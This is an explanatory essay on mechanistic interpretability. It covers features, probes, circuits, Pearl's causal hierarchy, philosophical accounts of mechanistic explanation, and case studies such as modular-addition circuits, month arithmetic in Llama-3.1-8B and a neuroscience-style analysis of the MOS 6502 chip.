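# Mapping a neural network and understanding it: description, correlation and cause

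## What is being mapped, and what would count as explaining it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and interactions that cause it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that an automatic training procedure has set. Its engineers know how the procedure works but often cannot say how the finished network arrives at a given answer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say this difficulty arises because people design how a network learns without deciding what it learns.

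In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn to represent a concept across many units. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found that the early layers of an image classifier respond to edges and the deeper ones to more complex patterns. Language researchers spent much of the following decade cataloguing what they could read from inside their models, and in 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that the readable parts connect to form understandable algorithms. Researchers can now label many of the parts of a large network, trace how some of them affect others, and edit them. Some researchers think a well-tested map of the parts is the explanation of what the network does, while others think even a complete map could leave the behaviour unexplained.

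### Inside a network

The inputs to a network are numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for pieces of text. The network passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. Each unit in a layer is a neuron, and the number it produces for a given input is its activation. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list that a layer produces. To compute its activation, a neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero.

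Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 1. On the inputs 3 and 4, its sum is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, so its activation is 3. On the inputs 1 and 4, its sum is −1 and its activation is 0. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next.

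Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Two sorts of component read from the stream and add to it. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, are blocks of ordinary neurons that work on each position separately. Writing $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ for the stream between the two steps, and leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this:

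$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attention}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}(h'_\ell)$$

Because every component only adds to the stream, the final stream is the starting list plus whatever each head and each MLP contributed. Barez and colleagues regard this as central to taking transformers apart. What a late head adds, though, depends on what earlier components have already added.

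Researchers can inspect all of these numbers and repeat a run exactly, and few other sciences have this much access to what they study. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021) describes the usual situation, in which a scientist has data generated by some causal mechanism but no access to the mechanism's precise form. Someone studying a network has the precise form, as billions of multiplications and additions, and wants to know what these operations do together.

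### Features, probes and circuits

Neurons are the obvious things to label, but some are hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several things that look unrelated to a human reader. One proposed reason is superposition. A network may encode more properties than its activations have dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. Researchers disagree about how many neurons are really unreadable.

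Many researchers therefore work with features. A feature is a direction or region in a network's activations that researchers take to stand for one property of the input. Suppose a feature is the direction (0.6, 0.8), and two numbers in the residual stream are 3 and 4. The feature's strength is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If the two numbers were 4 and −3 instead, the strength would be 0 even though neither number is close to zero, so neither number on its own shows whether the feature is present.

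Researchers define "feature" differently. For Barez and colleagues, a feature must predict a concept and also have a causal effect on that concept in the network's behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims about networks, use "feature" for any subspace of the activations and leave it to experiment to determine whether the subspace means anything. The looser definition is safer because it does not assume that the network uses what the researcher has found.

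There are several ways of finding features. A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations. For a probe of sentiment, the researcher records the activations at one layer for many sentences labelled positive or negative, fits a weighted sum that separates the two groups, and then checks it on fresh sentences. The researcher has to choose the property beforehand. With a sparse autoencoder nobody has to. This is a second model that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features out of a large learned set, so that $h \approx Dz$. The columns of $D$ are the feature directions, and $z$ lists how strongly each is present, with most entries at or near zero. Training makes the following quantity small:

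$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The squared term is the error in the rewriting. The other term penalizes every active feature, and a larger $\lambda$ increases the penalty. The result is a long list of unnamed directions, sometimes millions of them. People, or more often other language models, look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and suggest a label.

A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers propose as the cause of one behaviour. One of the best-known circuits continues repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, it makes C the likely next token. Barez and colleagues describe how two attention heads do this. An early head copies information about each token into the position that follows it, so the position of C contains information about B. At the second B, a later head attends mostly to positions containing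 that information, and so to C. Researchers first worked this out in a small transformer with two layers of attention and no MLPs. In larger models the arrangement is more complicated, but it still works by matching an earlier stretch of text.

### Pearl's three levels in a toy network

To find out whether a part of a network matters, researchers intervene on it by setting an activation to a chosen value and running the rest of the network. Ablation sets the activation to zero or to its average. Patching sets it to a value recorded on another run, and if that run used a different input, the patch is called an interchange intervention. Researchers usually judge the effect by how much some measure of the output changes, such as how much higher the network scores the right answer than a wrong one.

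These procedures rest on describing the network as a structural causal model, a set of variables each of which has an equation giving its value from the values of its causes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this description standard in the field. An intervention replaces an equation in the model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) distinguishes hard interventions, such as fixing a neuron at zero, from soft ones, which give a group of units a different formula to compute.

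A very small network shows why this is worth doing. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, two hidden neurons, $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 = x_2$, and the output $y = h_1$. In all the data researchers have, $x_1$ happens to equal $x_2$.

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about such systems into three levels. At the level of association, the question is what an observer can learn about one thing from seeing another, as a doctor learns about a disease from a symptom. This is written $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of $y$ given that one has observed $x$. In the toy network, $h_2$ predicts the output perfectly, so anyone who sees that $h_2$ is 3 can be certain that the output is 3. A probe trained on $h_2$ would never make a mistake, and more data of the same kind would never reveal a problem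 with it.

Questions about intervention concern what happens if somebody acts, such as whether my headache will go if I take an aspirin. Pearl writes this $P(y \mid do(x))$, where "do" means that someone has set the value of $x$ rather than just observed it. When the toy network runs on the inputs (3, 3), setting $h_2$ to 0 leaves the output at 3, so $h_2$ has no part in producing the output even though it predicts it. Setting $h_1$ to 0 instead drops the output to 0.

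Other rules for the output would have fitted the data equally well, and interventions are what tell them apart. On the inputs (3, 3):

| Rule for the output | Ordinary run | $h_2$ set to 0 | $h_1$ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y = h_1$ | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| $y = h_2$ | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| $y$ = the average of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| $y$ = the larger of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the bottom row, each neuron can compensate for the loss of the other, so the output falls only when both are set to zero. If ablating a single neuron has no effect, that is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the neuron doesn't contribute to the output.

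Counterfactual questions, such as whether aspirin stopped my headache, concern a case that has already happened. Pearl points out that no controlled experiment answers them directly, because nobody can go back and see what would have happened to the same people without the drug. We can nearly do this with a network. For example, if the network produced 3 on (3, 3) and we want to know what it would have produced had $h_1$ been 5, we can run (3, 3) again with $h_1$ set to 5. The output is 5.

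Joshi and colleagues are stricter, arguing that ordinary patching falls short of the counterfactual level because a counterfactual also needs a model of the variables involved and of what stays fixed when one of them changes. This seems too demanding for a single neuron. The network's own equations are the model, and if the network is deterministic, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* assumes, there is nothing to hold fixed besides the recorded input. Their objection is much stronger for something like a network's concept of refusal, for which nobody has written down equations.

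Someone who can answer counterfactual questions about a system can also answer questions at the levels below, but observations alone, however many, are not enough to answer questions about interventions. Pearl drew up the hierarchy to argue that learning systems fitted to data cannot reason about actions. Interpretability researchers instead use it to sort claims about networks.

### Describing, correlating, causing, explaining

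"The neuron $h_2$ takes the value of $x_2$" is a true description of part of the toy network, but it doesn't show whether that neuron has any effect. "On every example $h_2$ equals the output" reports a correlation. It is also true, but it is likely to mislead anyone who takes it to mean that the network uses $h_2$. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) criticizes probes on similar grounds, because they can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and recommends them only as a source of hypotheses. "Setting $h_1$ to 0 changes the output" reports a cause.

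None of these explains the behaviour yet. An explanation would be that the network copies its first input to its output through $h_1$ and ignores the second. This accounts for both ablations, and it predicts that the network will output 3 on the inputs (3, 5), which are unlike anything in the data. A further question is why the network copies the first input rather than the second. The examples could not have favoured either, because the two inputs always agree in them.

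When there is only one wire to follow, finding the cause of a behaviour almost explains it, but in a large network much more work remains. Barez and colleagues warn that changing a behaviour by intervening is a far weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it. A researcher may know that ablating a certain head ruins the model's answers without knowing what the head contributes or which other parts it relies on.

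An explanation is an account of the network in words, diagrams or equations, and whether it is right doesn't depend on who reads it. Understanding is what a person gains from the account. A complete list of a network's weights and operations is accurate, but almost nobody would understand the network better after reading it. Readers can also feel well informed by a tidy story about what a feature means when the story is false. Barez and colleagues think the field's habits encourage such stories, because researchers tend to demonstrate that their explanations are readable and pay less attention to faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what the network does internally. Their survey also reports doubts about whether every computation in a network has a faithful description in ordinary language. If some do not, people's vocabulary is part of what keeps them from understanding networks.

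Our understanding of a network is also different from any understanding the network has. Anybody can understand the toy network completely, but nobody would say it understands anything. A person might also grant that a program understands chess without knowing how it picks its moves. So success in mapping a network is not by itself evidence for or against its having thoughts. Whether it has thoughts depends partly on whether its internal states represent things, meaning that they stand for those things and can be wrong about them.

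### Where the standards of explanation come from

People who argue over whether a map explains a network mostly use standards from older arguments about biology and the brain. Most directly, they borrow the idea of a mechanism. In *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000), the philosophers of science Machamer, Darden and Craver analysed a mechanism as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes, using examples from neurobiology. On this view, explaining something means showing what its parts are, what each does, and how their arrangement produces the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* adds that these "new mechanists" do not mean that nature is a machine, and that they have generally declined to give necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mechanism. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) apply the idea to neural networks in *Unboxing the Black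 Box*. They note that a mechanism can take the form of a directed graph of its components, which is also how they define a circuit.

Carl Craver, one of the three, proposed a test in 2007 for which parts belong to a mechanism, which *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises. A part is a working component if intervening on it changes what the whole does, and intervening on what the whole does changes the part. In the toy network, $h_1$ passes because changing it changes the output, and changing the output by feeding in a new pair of equal inputs also changes $h_1$. The neuron $h_2$ passes only half the test, since it varies with the network's behaviour but has no effect on it. Michael Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini objected in 2017 that the test is impossible to carry out, because a clean intervention requires a part to vary independently of the whole that contains it, and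 no part can.

James Woodward, whom Joshi and colleagues list among the sources of the field's causal vocabulary, bases explanation on intervention, and his account requires less machinery. Roughly, $X$ causes $Y$ if some intervention on $X$ would change $Y$ while the background stays the same. Explaining $Y$ then means saying what it depends on, and so how it would have differed if other things had differed. "The output follows the first input" already explains something about the toy network without mentioning $h_1$, and it explains more the wider the range of inputs over which it holds. A cause can be a neuron or something as abstract as "the subject of the sentence", provided someone can say what intervening on it would involve. Causal abstraction is a formal attempt to say this by matching interventions on a network with interventions on a simpler algorithm.

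The remaining idea comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that we have to study an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers the procedure it uses and the form of the information it works on, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A full table of a network's weights belongs to the implementational level, so someone who follows Marr can accept every entry in it and still ask what the network is computing.

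A researcher can also use the levels to justify not looking for the parts of a network that carry out the computation. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) argues that hidden states can stand in for a model's algorithm even where the model does not use them to carry it out, and that these traces are good enough for a computational-level analysis if they yield correct predictions. By that standard, $h_2$ is acceptable evidence about what the toy network computes, though a mechanist would discard it. It predicts the output as long as the inputs match, but gives the wrong answer on (3, 5).

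## The view that finding the causal mechanism explains the network

On this view, a correct causal map fully explains the network. Once researchers know that the toy network copies its first input through $h_1$, they know why it gives the outputs it does. Why training produced such a network is a separate question. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, takes the slogan "explaining why by explaining how" for this approach from the philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen.

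One worry is that such explanations never end, because every part has workings of its own. Rabiza accepts that mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms, but points out that researchers stop at parts that people in their discipline consider unproblematic. This answer suits neural networks unusually well, because there is only multiplication and addition below the neurons.

### Explanations already inside the network

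Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a reason to expect that a network contains an explanation worth extracting. They start from generalisation, meaning success on inputs that were not in the training data. A network that had only memorised its examples would have no basis for handling new ones, so a network that generalises must have learned some regularity. People can state a regularity more briefly than the cases it covers, as one equation and a starting position give every later position of an ideal pendulum. The learned computations that take such a network from input to output therefore already amount to an implicit explanation of its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal version of this the "ur-explanation". The researcher's job is to extract it rather than invent an explanation that fits the outputs.

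An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the network's own activations, over some range of inputs. Matching activations isn't enough, because the false rule $y = h_2$ passes that test whenever the toy network's two inputs agree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi fix this later in the paper by also requiring the explanation to have the same causal structure as the network at every stage.

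Researchers cannot check their work against the ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore rely on the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not roughly true. They argue first that a network that predicts new data very well has probably captured real structure in the world, and second that a researcher's explanation that predicts the activations at every layer and holds up under interventions has probably captured the network. I find the second use more convincing, because interventions give a false explanation many more chances to fail.

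They also set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic interpretability:

- It must be *model-level*, which means that it explains the network and not the software around it. A chatbot may combine a network with a search tool and a program that picks the next word, and an explanation of the whole product is about a system.
- It must be *ontic*, or refer to things that exist. "The pen fell because the aether pushed it" describes a chain of causes, but there is no aether.
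- It must be *causal-mechanistic*, and go from cause to effect step by step without gaps. "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" cites a law. A mechanistic explanation would add that heated atoms vibrate more and move further apart.
- It must be *falsifiable*, so that some possible result would show it to be wrong. If the toy network output 5 on (3, 5), the claim that it copies its first input would be false.

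Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge a limitation of the model-level condition. When a network runs in a loop with tools or other networks, a perfect account of the network may not explain what the whole system does. The ontic condition is harder to apply than it looks, because nobody can point to a feature the way they can point to a neuron. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to posit before they could confirm they existed.

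### Whole systems, and which parts to divide them into

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue for the same kind of explanation on grounds of safety. Most methods for explaining AI answer narrow questions, such as which part of an image mattered most to one classification. Kästner and Crook call this "divide and conquer" and think no number of such answers can show how the system works. Testing isn't enough either, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. To anticipate what a system will do in an untested situation, people need to know how its parts work together.

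People who hold this view give the example of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the image doesn't explain why it outweighed the apple. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing about these neurons made the mistake easy to predict.

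Kästner and Crook want researchers to study networks as biologists study organisms. Researchers would break a behaviour into simpler jobs (decomposition), assign each job to a part (localisation), and then try to rebuild the whole from what they have learned (recomposition). Chris Olah's group did all of this with the neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families by what made them respond, and traced the connections backwards from the curve detectors to see what fed them. The neurons might have been detecting particular curved objects instead of curves in general, so the group tested them on artificial curves and found that fill and colour made no difference. One member of the group then set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, following the group's description, in which simple edge filters feed line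 detectors, which feed curve detectors. The replacement responded to images much as the original did, which would have been very unlikely if the description were wrong. The original has more than 50,000 parameters, but the description takes only a few sentences.

Neither example explains the whole network, however. The explanation of the CLIP mistake covers only a handful of neurons, and the curve circuit belongs to the early layers of one classifier. A partial map can reveal a danger, but the safety argument depends on ruling dangers out, which requires a nearly complete map.

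Researchers who decompose a network must also decide what its parts are. Single neurons are often unsuitable, and sparse autoencoders give different lists of features depending on the experimenter's choices. One broad feature in a short list may become several narrow ones in a longer list. Many researchers treat this "feature splitting" as a sign that they have not yet found the true features. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reply that there may be no single true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is the only mechanistic level. In the paper's view, researchers should choose the decomposition that best supports understanding, prediction and intervention for their purpose, and the best one for controlling outputs may not be the best for detecting deception. Williams and colleagues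 also want researchers to use more behavioural evidence, since the inputs on which a network fails can help identify the algorithm it uses.

This is in tension with the claim, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi also make, that a network has a unique ur-explanation. They grant that the best explanation for a reader depends on that reader's concepts and aims, and they quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people only ever interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". A network could have one causal structure and still allow several good descriptions of it. Even a pluralist can't accept every description, because $h_2$ doesn't cause the toy network's output, whatever the description's purpose.

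### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues reported the best-known success of this approach in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. This is modular addition, which people also use to work out times on a clock. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the resulting explanation of the network as an example of one that is explanatorily faithful.

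On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2.

The network does this with sines and cosines. It stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u \cos v - \sin u \sin v$$
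$$\sin(u+v) = \sin u \cos v + \cos u \sin v$$

The cosine and sine of 270 degrees are 0 and −1, and those of 150 degrees are −0.87 and 0.5. The identities give 0.5 and 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees. The network then gives every possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, where $a$ and $b$ are the inputs and $w$ is the angle of one step. The right answer, 2, scores 1, and its neighbour 3 scores 0.87.

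That is a narrow lead, and on a circle with 113 positions the nearest wrong answer would score above 0.998. The network widens the lead by using several circles with different steps and adding up the scores. Suppose the clock had a second circle on which each hour was 150 degrees. On this circle 2 would still score 1, but 3 would score −0.87, so their totals across both circles would be 2 and 0. No wrong answer would total more than 1. Nanda and colleagues' main network uses five circles, whose steps are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the basic step of 360/113 degrees.

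They had several kinds of evidence for this. Activations throughout the network rise and fall in regular waves as the inputs change, which suggests circles but doesn't show that the network uses them. The weights are stronger evidence. The matrix that turns the activations of the 512 MLP neurons into scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each circle, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of its size. For 433 of the neurons, a simple formula based on a single circle accounts for over 85% of the variation in their activations.

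Then they changed the network and measured its loss, the penalty for wrong or uncertain answers:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activations | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Remove only the ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of about 4.7, so the network does worse than chance without the ten directions. With only those directions, it does slightly better than it did before the intervention. This is a very clear result, but it also shows that the account doesn't match the network exactly, because a description that outperforms the network must leave out something the network does.

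The map also explained a sudden improvement during training. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest until roughly 10,000 passes through the data, when it rather suddenly began to generalise, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking". Nanda and colleagues measured the loss with only the five circles, and again without them, and found that the circuit had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400, although this was not visible in the test scores. The jump came later, when training pressure towards small weights removed the memorised answers.

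Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually work out such measures from a finished network and then apply them to its past. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when a jump would happen. In 2023 Vikrant Varma and colleagues did better at prediction with a different account, which explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one. According to Barez and colleagues, this account led Varma's team to predict and then confirm new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi say this explanation can be seen as non-ontic, because it depends on a hypothesised measure of efficiency. They don't claim that work outside their definition is worthless, and this case suggests that some of it explains things a map of the parts does not.

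### Clocks, pizzas and a common algorithm

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. Later that year, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change in a network's design could lead it to learn a different algorithm. They trained two transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. One was standard, and in the other they fixed the attention so that it treated all positions alike. Both arranged numbers in circles and reached perfect accuracy, but the standard one used the rotation method, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, while the other used a method they call the Pizza.

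The Pizza takes the midpoint of the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock, 9 and 5 add up to 2, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 210 degrees. The midpoint of 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, lies directly opposite, at 30 degrees. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on one line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint, much like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on. This needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, whereas the Clock has to multiply activations together, which attention can do.

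Unlike the Clock, the Pizza cannot use one circle to add numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 4 and 10, for example, is the centre, which lies on every line. The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, which is 0.5 for 9 and 5 and 0 for 4 and 10. Using several circles compensates for this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

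This gave Zhong and colleagues a way to tell the methods apart. The score of the right answer should depend on how far apart the inputs are if a network uses the Pizza method, but not if it uses the Clock. The two networks differed in this way. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores. The Clock formula still accounted for about 75%, although the network was not using the Clock. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might have taken it for a rough but correct account. Partial success at prediction is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has found the mechanism.

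Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention and found a fairly sharp switch between the two methods, with some networks possibly mixing them. These findings refuted the natural assumption that networks learning the same task from the same data would learn the same algorithm, but they did not refute the account of the original network.

Two works from 2025 treat the Clock and Pizza methods as one at a more abstract level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 12 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4, it must be 2. Because 59 is prime, it doesn't split into smaller cycles like this, so the networks use nearly even spacing instead.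 In one Pizza network, a neuron that responds strongly to some number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of spaced-out candidates, and several groups together single one out.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that networks of several designs all approximate the same geometrical map and differ only in their intermediate steps. In this map, a pair of numbers corresponds to a position on each of two circles, and all such pairs together form the surface of a doughnut. Addition sends each point of the doughnut to a point on a single circle.

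The doughnut hypothesis seems to me close to a restatement of the task, because any network that starts with circles and gets the remainders right must approximate that map somehow. The remainder account is a stronger claim, since it predicts which numbers a neuron will respond to. But Clock and Pizza still differ under both accounts, because only the Pizza's scores drop when the inputs are nearly opposite. The abstract account is useful for seeing what the networks have in common, but predicting where a network's scores will be low requires the detailed one. Williams and colleagues' advice about choosing a decomposition works well here.

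Researchers are also still studying the original circuit. If it added angles perfectly, each of its five circles would multiply complex numbers, which rotates and scales small shapes without distorting them. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) measures how far the trained circuit departs from this. The measurements rely on inputs between whole numbers, which the network never receives in normal use, so they test how exact the description is, not whether the network adds correctly. The 2023 account was complete only to the precision its tests required, so "fully" was too strong a word.

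### Months and weekdays in a language model

A network that learned only to add is a favourable case. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for similar arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model with eight billion parameters. They asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. When the answer was at most one full cycle away, the model correctly answered 82% of the questions about months, 92% of those about weekdays and 97% of those about hours.

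To find the month six months after August, Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It does not rotate six months around a twelve-month circle, although that was a reasonable guess given what small transformers do and the earlier finding that language models arrange months and weekdays in circles.

Feucht and colleagues established this with interchange interventions. They took the part of the activations that carries the sum when the model reads "6+8=" and inserted it, around the 18th layer, into a question about months. The model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Conversely, inserting activations from "six months after August" into an addition problem made it answer 14. Sometimes it answered 114, perhaps because sums of months never need a hundreds digit. When the inserted activations came from questions about months,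 the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. The circle of months does not reliably appear at the position where the model produces its answer until layers 22 to 25, after the addition is done.

Llama adds using circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps, which suit decimal numbers, rather than every 7 or 12. In the 18th layer's MLP, just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Setting them to zero cut the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the MLP's other neurons to zero instead cut it only to 86%.

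This is good evidence for the mechanists' view. A catalogue of Llama's features would have included the circle of months and encouraged the wrong explanation, which causal tests corrected. The right explanation also accounts for some of Llama's mistakes. Llama answers "twenty months after October" incorrectly, but when Feucht and colleagues moved its activations into an addition problem, they could often recover the correct sum, 30. They recovered the correct sum for 63% of the month questions that Llama got wrong. In those cases, Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

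They did not work out how the model does the conversion, so their account stops just before the step that causes these mistakes. They also studied only one model and only questions about counting forwards. To change answers by adjusting the circles directly, they had to make the adjustment ten times its natural size, which they take as a sign that the circles alone may not fully control what happens later. They convincingly explain one step in answering one kind of question, which is still far from the functional understanding of a whole system that Kästner and Crook ask for.

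### Whether people could follow the explanation

A correct map only helps if somebody can understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that humans will be able to do so the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, it is that they can understand most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture the principle without arguing that it is true, but they think mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless at least the weak form holds.

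The principle allows for networks that use concepts nobody has yet, if people could learn them from a good explanation. It rules out any large role for what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to the network's computation but which no explanation could teach a human. It also assumes that suitable explanations are fairly short. Their length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters and should not depend on how many inputs they cover. Readers may take as much time as they need and use notes and other tools to make up for limited memory.

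This idea draws on an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps any mind above some threshold can likewise understand any other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it to later work to define the "explanatory complexity class" that would mark the threshold. Until someone does, a network that nobody can understand would not count against the strong principle, because its defenders could always place it in a higher class. This is a problem because the principle is meant to support a falsifiable science.

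The arithmetic studies give the principle some support, since researchers found trigonometry and base-10 addition in the networks. But they chose tasks whose mathematics people already knew, and they still explained only some of the networks. Of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy, only 34% arranged their numbers in clean circles. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The rest used lines, twisted curves in three dimensions and other arrangements. Zhong and colleagues did not analyze in detail how those networks add, and left that for future work.

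## The view that a complete map can leave the network unexplained

Anyone can download Llama-3.1-8B and read all eight billion of its parameters, or record every activation on any input. In that sense the model is already fully transparent. Yet it took a long series of experiments to find out how the model computes which month comes six months after August, and nobody has yet explained the last step. Some researchers conclude that even complete transparency may not bring understanding.

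This concern predates large language models. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks for which researchers know every connection, the activity of every neuron, the learning rule and the full training history. Even with this information, it was unclear what it would mean to understand such a network, or whether someone could have understood it by measuring less.

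### A chip with no secrets

Neuroscientists can seldom check their methods against the right answer, because nobody knows how the brain works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers do understand, the MOS 6502, which was the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari Video Game System. An earlier project had removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out the connections between its 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that do all of a chip's work. A simulation based on this wiring runs the original software, and Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They studied only how the games start up, because the simulation was too slow for anyone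 to play them for long.

Neuroscientists often infer what a brain region does from what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording tested each transistor this way, jamming it on and checking whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped just one. Losing any of the others, a little under half of the transistors, made no difference.

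Some of the 186 transistors are needed for Donkey Kong to start, but they make up adders and other simple parts that have nothing to do with any particular game. A fourth game would probably have produced a different list. Jamming a transistor is an intervention, so the experiment showed cause and not just correlation. But it would be wrong to conclude that these transistors are specialized for Donkey Kong.

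Jonas and Kording's other methods did no better. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different areas of the chip rose and fell in rhythms much like those of a brain, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation. A test of whether one area's past activity helps to predict another's found some real influences and missed others. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals, one matched the clock that synchronizes the chip and another matched the switch between reading and writing memory. Both are real variables in the chip, and an interpretability researcher would be pleased to find their equivalents in a network, but finding these two variables does not explain how the chip processes information.

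Jonas and Kording blame the methods rather than the chip. Starting a game uses many kinds of computation at once, so they think jamming transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could then have looked for one.

So complete data and respectable methods can miss an explanation that exists. The study does not show that a fully mapped system can lack an explanation, since the processor has one that computer science undergraduates learn. But a small team designed the 6502 out of separate, named modules, while nobody designed the parts of a trained network, and there may be no comparable explanation of how the network works.

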